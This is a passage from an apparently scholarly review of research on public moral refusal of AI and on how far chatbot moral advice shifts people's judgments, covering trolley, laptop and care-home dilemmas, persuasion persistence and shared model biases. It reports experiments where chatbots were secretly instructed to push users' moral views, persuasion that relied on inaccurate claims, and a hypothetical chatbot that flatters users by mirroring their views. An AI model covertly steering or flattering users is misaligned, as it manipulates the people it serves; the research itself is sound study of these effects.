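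*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper with Victória Oldemburgo de Mello as first author, found that moral language was about as common in US news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 as in those about genetically modified food and vaccines. The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents showed three signs of moral conviction: good consequences would not change their view, they found a small amount of AI no more acceptable than a large one, and they applied their objection to everyone. Attitudes to the different uses were also correlated, as if they came from one general feeling about AI. But opponents mostly gave practical reasons for their views.

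To see whether these attitudes affected behaviour, the researchers returned 75 and 573 days later and gave participants a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. This is the best evidence that moral refusal lasts and that people will give up some advantage to maintain it. The finding is still a correlation, and people who moralized AI may also have been less practised at using it.

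The evidence is weaker for chatbots, the use most relevant to moral advice. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this appears not to have been true for chatbots, the fourth use studied. Inzlicht also stresses that the moralizers are a minority, even if a loud one.

His inference from shifting reasons is also doubtful. A person with four objections to AI still has three after someone answers the first. It can also be reasonable to be unmoved by benefits. If a company trained a model on a novelist's books without asking, telling the novelist how useful the model is doesn't address the complaint, whereas a licence and a payment might settle it. So a person can maintain an objection despite evidence about costs and benefits, yet still reconsider it in light of other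 facts. Oldemburgo de Mello's follow-up, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it actually is.

### What the refusers object to

Many people never agreed to have their writing and pictures used to train AI, and this is one of the main complaints about it. Georgia Tech's *'AI Veganism'*, an article comparing people who refuse AI to vegans, cites research in which users who knew about the lack of consent were more likely to avoid AI.

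A closely related complaint is about labour. American writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to stop companies from training AI on their work without consent or pay. Amateurs and freelancers have no union to negotiate for them. Workers who spoke to The Washington Post feared that junior staff who rely on AI will never learn the job well enough to train anyone else.

The environmental objection to AI is that data centres consume a lot of electricity and water. Greater efficiency may not reduce this, because people tend to use more computing when it gets cheaper. This objection is the most likely to become partisan. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. But 46% of heavy users expected this too, compared with 54% of non-users, so the belief evidently does not stop many people from using AI.

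None of these three objections implies anything about care homes. A refuser who cares about artists' rights could agree with Anna on every moral question she puts to a chatbot. So refusers could become a recognisable group and still differ from deferrers only on AI.

Loss of skill bears more directly on moral advice. Ellen Rugaber, a 16-year-old in Virginia, told The Washington Post that learning to do one's own work is part of growing up. Someone who feels that way about moral decisions has a reason to refuse even excellent advice and to want their children to refuse it too. The belief that AI use weakens thinking is stronger than the evidence for it. Georgia Tech cites a Microsoft study in which people who were more confident in using AI showed less critical thinking, but this does not show that AI advice makes anyone a worse judge of right and wrong.

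Georgia Tech's article also gives a reason to doubt that refusal of AI will fade. The last people to take up a technology are usually slow to adopt anything, but some of those refusing AI are college students, who would normally be among the first. Similarly, vegans don't return to meat through familiarity, because unfamiliarity was never their reason for avoiding it. By the highest estimate, vegans make up about 4% of Americans, which has been enough to sustain vegan restaurants and food brands.

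### The Wharton experiment

An experiment from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania is evidence against this picture of fixed conviction. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote its own answers after seeing one example of Appiah's style. In a pilot study, people who did not know who had written each answer, including a small panel of clergy and academics, rated Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful.

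The main experiment assigned 642 people at random to three groups:

| Group | What they saw | What they chose between | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI | 72.6% |
| B | Both answers, labelled | Which answer was more useful | 53.2% |
| C | Both answers, unlabelled | Which answer was more useful | 46.3% |

Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026), the university's report on the study, describes participants as resistant at first and more accepting later. The experiment cannot show that change, because each group contained different people and nobody answered both before and after. Groups A and B also answered different questions. A person can find the AI's answer more useful than Appiah's and still not want advice from a machine. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change in wording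 may explain part of the drop.

Groups B and C make a cleaner comparison, since both answered the same question about the same texts. There the label lowered the AI's score by about 7 points. If most people's reluctance were a matter of principle, the drop would probably be larger, though someone who refuses AI on principle might still admit that an answer is useful. Some reluctance may also have little to do with quality, in which case a better model would not change it. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people want to hear from someone who has suffered and loved.

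In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose GPT-4 less often after reading its answer. These tended to be the less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. In these cases, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had given abstract advice.

The averages could also hide a committed minority. Each person judged five dilemmas, and the raw data are public, so researchers could count how many people in Group B chose Appiah all five times. If everyone had the same 53.2% chance of choosing him each time, about 4% would do so by luck. A share much higher than that, and well above Group C's, would suggest that a few people reject AI advice whatever its quality, while most set aside their doubts when the advice is good. That would reconcile the Wharton result with the moralization study.

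### Telling hardening refusal from slow adoption

A falling number of non-users fits both accounts, so other observations have to separate them.

| Observation | Slow adoption | Hardening refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for not using AI | No need for it, no skill, doubts about accuracy | Using it is wrong, for other people too |
| Effect of better AI | Refusal falls | Refusal stays the same |
| Who refuses | Mostly older and less educated people | Also young, educated and technically able people |
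| The same people a year later | Many non-users have started | Non-users have not started, and some users have quit |
| Group gaps in use | Vanish after adjusting for age, education and job | Remain after adjusting |
| Children | Parents don't mind if they use AI | Parents forbid it and look for schools that do |

The trend in AI use during 2025 looked like ordinary adoption. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November, and that more people used it at every level of education.

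In Annenberg's 2026 surveys, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July, and almost-daily use fell from 22% to 16%. Most of the same people answered both times, so a change in the sample is unlikely to be the cause. But non-use rose most among people aged 65 and over, from 25% to 34%, which looks more like losing interest than a moral boycott. Four months is also too short to tell whether people quit AI or only paused.

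Young adults are a better group to check for hardening. As in Britain, young Americans use AI more than their elders but are more pessimistic about it. In the Pew survey, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, the highest share of any age group. Most of them already use chatbots, so those who stop are unlikely to be stopping for lack of skill. Among Americans as a whole, the share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026, according to the Rutgers surveys.

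Researchers could learn most by asking people how they feel about others using AI. Someone who merely prefers not to use chatbots will not care if a friend consults one about a divorce, but a member of a group with a norm against it will. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to this, since it asked whether people's objections applied to everyone, but people can think something is wrong for everyone without ending a friendship or moving a child to another school over it.

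## Measuring how far AI advice moves moral judgments

In the Wharton experiment, people chose the advice they found more useful. Nobody asked them what the letter writers ought to do, so the results can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A lasting split between people who defer to AI advice and people who refuse it requires that the advice change moral judgments and that those changes persist.

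Experiments leave little doubt that a few sentences from a chatbot can shift people's answers to a moral question within minutes. It is much less certain that the shift lasts, or that it happens when people consult a chatbot about their own lives.

### The basic experiment

To test advice about a case like Anna's, researchers could describe a woman whose mother has started to fall and ask participants to mark on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour a care home. A chatbot would then recommend the home to a random half of the participants and care by the daughter to the rest, and everyone would mark the scale again. If the two halves' ratings moved in opposite directions, the advice must have moved them, because nothing else differed between the groups.

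Some researchers skip the first judgment and compare only the final answers. Participants then have no earlier answer to stay consistent with, but the result is harder to interpret. If 70% of the participants given one recommendation and 30% of those given the other favour the care home, one recommendation alone could have caused the whole gap.

The adviser in a study can be a live chatbot or a fixed text attributed to a chatbot. With a fixed text, researchers know exactly what people responded to, while a live chatbot is closer to ordinary use. The moral question can come from an everyday dilemma or from a thought experiment that nobody will face, and people may change their views on thought experiments more easily. Researchers can also instruct the chatbot to argue for one side, which shows how much influence it could have. That may be far more than it has when it answers normally.

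People who answer again one minute after getting the advice may be answering out of politeness or guessing what the researchers hope to find, so an answer several weeks later is better evidence that they changed their minds.

### Advice without reasons

In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) describe an early experiment with ChatGPT, which they published in 2023, and a larger follow-up. The early experiment used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger onto the tracks.

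In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it in several different wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed participants one of these answers. When the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger, 63% of those who read advice to push thought it was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. When the advice appeared to come from a human moral adviser, the shares were 72% and 17%.

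One explanation was that ChatGPT had argued well. To test this, Krügel and colleagues ran the follow-up in May 2023 and removed the argument from half of the texts, leaving only the recommendation. The 1,269 people in the analysis gave these answers:

| Supposed adviser | Form of advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With reasons | 70% | 27% |
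| ChatGPT | Without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | With reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | Without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice, for either adviser. Participants did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible with reasons, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without them.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is unpleasant, that any advice offers an easy way out, and that people justify the choice to themselves afterwards. Among participants who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority but rated the identical text as more plausible. Another possibility is that people expected less of a chatbot and so judged its text more generously. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of the follow-up,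 says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

The gaps in the table probably exaggerate the influence of ordinary advice, because the analysis left out everyone who could not correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. That removed the people who had paid the least attention. Reasons can also add little in the trolley problem, since anyone who has read it already knows that five lives are at stake against one. But Anna's chatbot could point out something she had overlooked.

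### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues used dilemmas closer to questions people might actually ask. In one, someone agrees to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants in all three studies were British and answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first study, 189 participants read advice on six dilemmas and then judged each one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference.

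In the second study, 490 people first talked to a live chatbot called AdviceAI, believing they were helping to test it. The researchers had instructed it to give useless answers to half of them. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version −33 and the useful version 38 on a scale from −50 to 50.

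AdviceAI then appeared to give sensible advice on a dilemma that the participants had already judged. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the chatbot's earlier advice had been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points after useful advice and 11 after absurd advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Altruistic advice probably moved people less because most already leaned towards the altruistic option and had less room to move.

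The third study tested whether the reasons given for the advice mattered. All 663 participants talked to the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group got the same reasoned advice as before. Another got the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The last group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

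| Reasons for the selfish option | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Good | About 10 points towards it |
| None | 7 points towards it |
| Absurd | 7 points away from it |

The difference between giving good reasons and giving none was not statistically significant. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so good reasons may have added nothing or as much as 7 points. The experiment shows that a recommendation without reasons is enough to move people, but it does not show that reasons have no effect. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

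The researchers conclude that people defer unless something in the advice looks plainly wrong, a rule they call "seems good enough". This explains why the potted plants in an earlier answer did no harm, since people seem to have judged each piece of advice separately.

However, the case for deference has a gap. The restated dilemma reminded readers that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason to choose the selfish option. Even though the chatbot gave no reason for its advice, some people may have reconsidered this one for themselves after seeing the selfish option recommended.

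The size of the effect is also uncertain. For their second study, Landes and colleagues chose two dilemmas on which advice had shifted judgments in the first. The same reasoned advice from the same useful chatbot moved judgments about 18 points in the second study but only 10 in the third.

Reasons may matter more when they contain facts that people don't know. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports by far the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults. Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The claims did not have to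 be true to persuade people. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Advice can supply dozens of relevant facts on a question about social care policy, but very few on a dilemma about a laptop. Anna's question is somewhere in between, since she may not know how people with her mother's condition usually fare in care homes.

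### Stated distrust and actual influence

Many people say they distrust AI on moral questions, but in these experiments distrust mostly didn't protect participants from its influence. The British participants in the first study by Landes and colleagues rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's, by 58 points to 51, but followed both equally.

People also misjudged the effect on themselves. After the laptop advice in the third study, participants said to what extent they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended. The three groups gave almost identical responses, although two had moved towards the recommendation and one had moved away from it. Asking people in surveys whether they trust AI, or whether it has changed their mind, is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

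*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about people who don't use AI. Its 130 Japanese participants included 74 people aged 65 to 83, only nine of whom had ever used a chatbot. Everyone judged the bridge problem and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. They then watched a video of ChatGPT composing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again.

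Overall, 32% of people changed their judgment on the switch problem and 37% on the bridge problem. Older people did so somewhat more often than students, though that difference could be due to chance. Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who changed their judgment. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to change it on both problems, and people who had felt unsure of their answer were more likely to change it on the switch problem.

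Some of these people might have switched anyway. No group judged the problems twice without an argument in between, and a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as switching. An experimenter also sat with the participants and reminded them of their first answer, which may have made some feel they were expected to reconsider. Without a human adviser for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the effect was due to AI.

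Even so, avoiding chatbots did not seem to make people resistant to their advice. If that holds more widely, non-users keep their views because they don't hear the advice, and could change their minds if a relative passed it on. People who refuse AI on principle may react differently, and they would be unlikely to volunteer for such an experiment.

In this study, 27% of the Japanese participants approved of pushing the stranger before reading any argument. In the earlier trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a similar share approved after ChatGPT had advised against pushing. If the two populations started with similar views, the advice against pushing changed very little, and nearly all of the change came from people whom ChatGPT had advised to push.

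Conversely, people can trust AI advice more than human advice without being more influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people make a real decision about donating money, either alone or after discussing it with a chatbot or another person. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and it offered more facts and opinions. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

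The donation result is the most important evidence against a large effect because the decision had consequences, unlike an answer about an imaginary laptop. But comparing average donations could miss the chatbot's influence if it persuaded some people to give more and others to give less, since those changes could cancel out.

The qualities that attract people to an adviser may also differ from those that change their judgments. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States and showed each three AI advisers. One recommended the option that fit the person's values and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

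Across eight everyday dilemmas, people most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched them on both values and option and 29% for the one that matched only on the option. Reasons therefore mattered when people chose an adviser, even though they had added little to how much advice swayed people in the laptop experiment. Many people also seem willing to hear a case against the option their values favour, which gives AI advice a chance to change their minds.

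Park and colleagues did not test whether anyone's judgment changed. They also used a questionnaire to infer which option fit each participant's values, so some may have chosen the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it.

### How long the change lasts

Krügel, Landes and their colleagues measured judgments only within the session. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found may fade quickly, because psychologists have found that people keep a new view longer when they have thought about the arguments for it. Two experiments with live chatbots tested moral judgments again after two weeks.

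Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned as a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall results, and the other as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

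The scoring method, process dissociation, separates two reasons someone might accept a harmful act: they care about results, or they don't mind harm much. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act does more good than harm. In the other ten it does not, so utilitarianism and deontology both reject it. The utilitarian score, U, is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the second ten minus the share they reject in the first ten. The deontological score, D, is the share they reject in the first ten divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects five of the first ten and nine of the second has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

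Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot kept about 70% of their shift, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one kept about 80%. The groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.73 on the utilitarian one. A standard deviation is the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations medium-sized.

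Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may simply have remembered their answers. The session was also unusually intense, with about 49 exchanges per person.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter conversations. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. After rating each act, they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

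When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Forty-seven people completed the follow-up, and only 26 of them had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to push up.

The evidence that the effect grew over the two weeks is weak, although the study's summary describes it as growing. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. High ratings also tend to fall and low ones to rise when people answer again, even without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts the chatbot had not discussed. Over the two weeks, the high ratings of these acts fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. So the difference the chatbot had made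 was shrinking, at least for leniency.

The comparison with neutral conversations also does not rule out that five minutes of thinking about why a manager might promote a relative could soften a harsh judgment, even if the chatbot took no side. A balanced conversation about the same act would have been a fairer comparison.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human persuasion, because an older study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. They did not test a human persuader. They also infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because participants rated both versions of the chatbot as equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect at best, since a person can realise that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

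Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the largest study, found much more fading. When they contacted some of their participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The study measured political opinions, which news and other people might also have changed in the meantime. This is still the best available estimate of how much of a single conversation's effect lasts, because the sample was much larger.

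### Whether the change spreads to other questions

For two groups to develop different moralities, advice on some cases would have to affect judgments about other cases, because a person who changes their mind about one laptop has not changed their values.

Lyu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 274 Americans. Participants discussed the 20 dilemmas with a chatbot or judged them alone, then rated their willingness to vote for 11 policies that the chatbot had never mentioned, including abortion rights, the death penalty and a ban on private gun ownership. The deontological chatbot made people more deontological, and this change was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The largest effect was half a point on a seven-point scale, for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

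The proposals come from both the left and the right, so the pattern looks more like a general reluctance to approve anything new that might do harm than a political shift. The figures are also only indirect effects, meaning they estimate the part of a difference in policy views that occurs through the change in moral scores. Such an effect can appear even when the groups' overall support for a policy is the same.

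In the Hong Kong experiment, the change in moral judgments did not reliably carry over to a closely related question about how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot's arguments shifted punishment ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared after two weeks. At the follow-up, participants wanted harsher punishment for acts that the chatbot had presented as worse, but its arguments for leniency had no significant effect on punishment ratings at any point. The chatbot's instructions covered only how immoral the acts were, which may partly explain why its effect on punishment ratings was less reliable.

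### From experiments to ordinary use

The table converts the average movement right after the advice into points out of 100, so that the sizes of these effects are easier to compare.

| Experiment | People | Movement | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, second study | 490 | 18 (selfish advice), 6 to 11 (altruistic advice) | No follow-up |
| Landes and colleagues, third study | 663 | 10 (good reasons), 7 (no reasons) | No follow-up |
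| Teng and colleagues | 53 | 16 (stricter), 6 (more lenient) | No significant change after two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 9 on average | About 40% left after a month |

Most of the figures are between 6 and 18 points, which is noticeable but far from a complete change of view. Small experiments tend to produce exaggerated estimates, because a small sample gives a statistically significant result only when the measured effect happens to be large. The 9-point figure is therefore the safest starting point, although it comes from politics and from models instructed to persuade.

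Those instructions are the biggest difference from ordinary use. In every experiment in the table, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would take. An ordinary chatbot might present both sides or agree with what the user already seems to think. Its advice would then move people less, or in no consistent direction.

Other differences could make the experiments understate the effect. Landes and colleagues gave the crucial advice in short fixed texts, while Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The chatbots in the table also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may persuade better. The later of two GPT-4o versions, released about seven months apart, was 3.5 points more persuasive.

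Some participants must have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Someone who judges a case, hears a chatbot argue against them and then judges the same case again can see that the experiment is testing whether they change their judgment. Participants who were given absurd reasons moved away from the chatbot's recommendation, which suggests that people don't simply do as it recommends. But the lack of any effect on real donations fits the suspicion that some of the movement in other experiments was a change in what people said and not in what they would do.

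People who defer to AI would receive advice repeatedly, which none of these experiments tested. Suppose someone gets advice once a month that always leans the same way, each conversation moves their judgment by 9 points, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, the total shift levels off at 9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, each conversation adds 3.6 points, and the total passes 40 within a year. A single follow-up after a month can't distinguish between these patterns. Both calculations assume that every conversation concerns the same question and has the same effect, which is unlikely in real life.

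Finally, the experiments gave advice to people who had not asked for it. People who turn to a chatbot with a moral problem are probably less sure of the answer, and in the Japanese study people who found the judgment difficult were easier to move. When Park and colleagues let participants decline all three AI advisers, people with the weakest priorities between competing values did so in 5% of their choices, compared with 17% for people with the strongest. AI advice may therefore affect the people who seek it more than it affected the average participant in these experiments.

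## Finding which way the advice pulls

Advice that changes people's judgments can make deferrers agree more, make them agree less, or leave their average judgment unchanged. Researchers chose the direction of the advice in the persuasion experiments, but in ordinary use it depends on how companies train their models and what users type.

### Anna's question in three cases

Suppose four deferrers and four refusers rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they favour a care home for a parent like Anna's. Each group's ratings are 20, 40, 60 and 80, so both averages are 50. The refusers' ratings stay the same. Each deferrer asks a chatbot and moves 30% of the way towards the rating the chatbot's answer supports, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

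With a common lean, every chatbot favours the care home and supports a rating of 80. With mirroring, the chatbot tells each user they are right, which supports 0 for people below 50 and 100 for people above it. With rival advisers, one company's chatbot supports 80 and another's supports 20. The people who started at 20 and 80 use the first chatbot, and the other two people use the second.

| What the chatbots do | Deferrers' new ratings | Deferrers' average | Result |
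|---|---|---|---|
| All favour the care home | 38, 52, 66, 80 | 59 | Deferrers are more alike and 9 points from refusers |
| Each reinforces its user's view | 14, 28, 72, 86 | 50 | Deferrers are further apart, with no gap from refusers |
| Two rivals disagree | 38 and 80; 34 and 48 | 59 and 41 | Deferrers split among themselves |
| All favour a middle position | 29, 43, 57, 71 | 50 | Deferrers are more alike, with no gap from refusers |

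Only the common lean produces a camp of deferrers and a camp of refusers. The last row looks similar because every chatbot gives the same advice there too, but the deferrers grow more alike without moving away from the refusers on average. To show that chatbots are pulling deferrers away from refusers, a study must find both that the chatbots agree and that their advice differs from what refusers think on average.

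Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving several companies' chatbots the same dilemma from users who state different views. Advice that changes with the user's view indicates mirroring. If it changes with the company instead, the chatbots favor different positions. If it changes with neither, they share a position that researchers can compare with the judgments of people who don't use AI. Existing studies each do part of this.

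### Similar values across models

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models resemble each other. The researchers gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each option expressed a different one of ten values, such as security, tradition or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

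The method exaggerates this contrast. Each person answered only about 110 questions, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69% of the time, so chance made their profiles look less alike. The profiles also add up choices over thousands of questions, so two models that choose benevolence equally often could look alike even if they disagree about when to choose it.

The models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's, which matters more for a split between deferrers and refusers. Models and people ranked the values in nearly the same order, although the strength of their preferences differed. This resembles the bottom row of the table. Deferrers with unusual values would move towards the middle, but deferrers as a whole would not necessarily move away from refusers.

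Russo, Nozza and colleagues found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026) that models draw on a narrower range of moral considerations than people do. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent of two declines to pay for a brother's graduate degree. They rewrote the posts to remove the forum's style, then asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, about 32 times on average.

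The models' verdicts mostly matched the commenters' when nearly all the commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points on average. Models often settled on a single verdict in such cases, usually "acceptable" according to an earlier version of the paper (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025).

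Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons for these verdicts into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' reasons and 35.2% in people's. The two top tens shared nine values, so the models were relying more heavily on values that people also commonly cite. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Comparing 32 people with one model answering 32 times is a fair way to judge homogenization, even though the people will naturally raise more considerations, because 32 people who would once have asked different relatives may now ask the same chatbot.

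Emphasizing autonomy does not settle Anna's question, because her mother's autonomy is a reason to let her mother stay at home and Anna's own is a reason to choose the care home. People who defer to the advice might therefore disagree about what to do but all come to see the problem as one of who gets to choose, whereas Ben might see it as a question of what a son owes his mother.

### Favouring inaction and answering "no"

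Models also share some tendencies that have little to do with values. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing models with people, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first study, four models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. On the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. On the group problems, they chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

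Models also showed both the preference for inaction and the tendency to answer "no" in everyday conflicts from Reddit. Chatbot training seems to cause both tendencies, since the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them and a version without this training showed neither. Companies can therefore make their models lean the same way without intending to.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses paired questions to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver intervenes. A model that favours a quick death should answer "yes" to having the friend kill the deer and "no" to stopping the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer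 to suffer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second.

All eight models gave this inconsistent pair of answers, at rates from 6% to 55% across 218 scenarios. The average was about 30%, but Lee and colleagues had picked scenarios on which moral philosophies conflict, and the average was about 17% in a random sample from the larger pool. Larger models gave the pair less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it made the opposite error more often than this one, answering "yes" to both questions in 23% of scenarios.

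A model with this tendency would answer "no" if Anna asked whether to move her mother into a care home, and also "no" if she had already accepted a place and asked whether to cancel it. The shared tendency therefore doesn't consistently favour either side of the care home question. It could make deferrers more likely than refusers to continue with whatever is already under way. The two groups would then differ in how readily they act, but they could still agree about what children owe their parents.

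### How chatbots treat religion

Two studies from May 2026 tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions on matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. The questions did not mention religion, but many people might consider it relevant. On average, only about 8% of answers mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader. Most models had similar rates, although Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more often. By contrast, 1,125 Americans who rated such questions thought on average that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion.

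Models leave religion out less often than the 8% figure implies. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept those where the models' answers differed most from what people expected. This selection also makes the models look more alike, because a question was more likely to be kept if almost no model mentioned religion. One of the questions was "How old is the universe?", which has little need for a religious answer. Another came from someone who had made many mistakes in the past year. GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, yet the researchers present its answer as leaving religion out.

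Even so, this is the clearest sign that the chatbot's advice differs from what someone like Ben would hear. His priest might mention the commandment to honour one's parents, which Anna's chatbot probably would not. But many people who get the chatbot's advice are religious, so its secular advice might mostly change opinion inside congregations.

The other study found much less agreement between models. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user, a lifelong member of one religion, tell 20 models about feeling drawn to another. The 14 options included atheism and agnosticism, and the researchers tested every pair in both directions. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

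On average, the models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism than about leaving it, and the reverse was true for Jehovah's Witnesses. But for nine of the 14 options, fewer than 75% of the models agreed, which was the researchers' threshold for calling a lean shared. Buddhism looked balanced on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 leaned against it. Anthropic's models on average discouraged people from changing religion, and other companies' models encouraged it.

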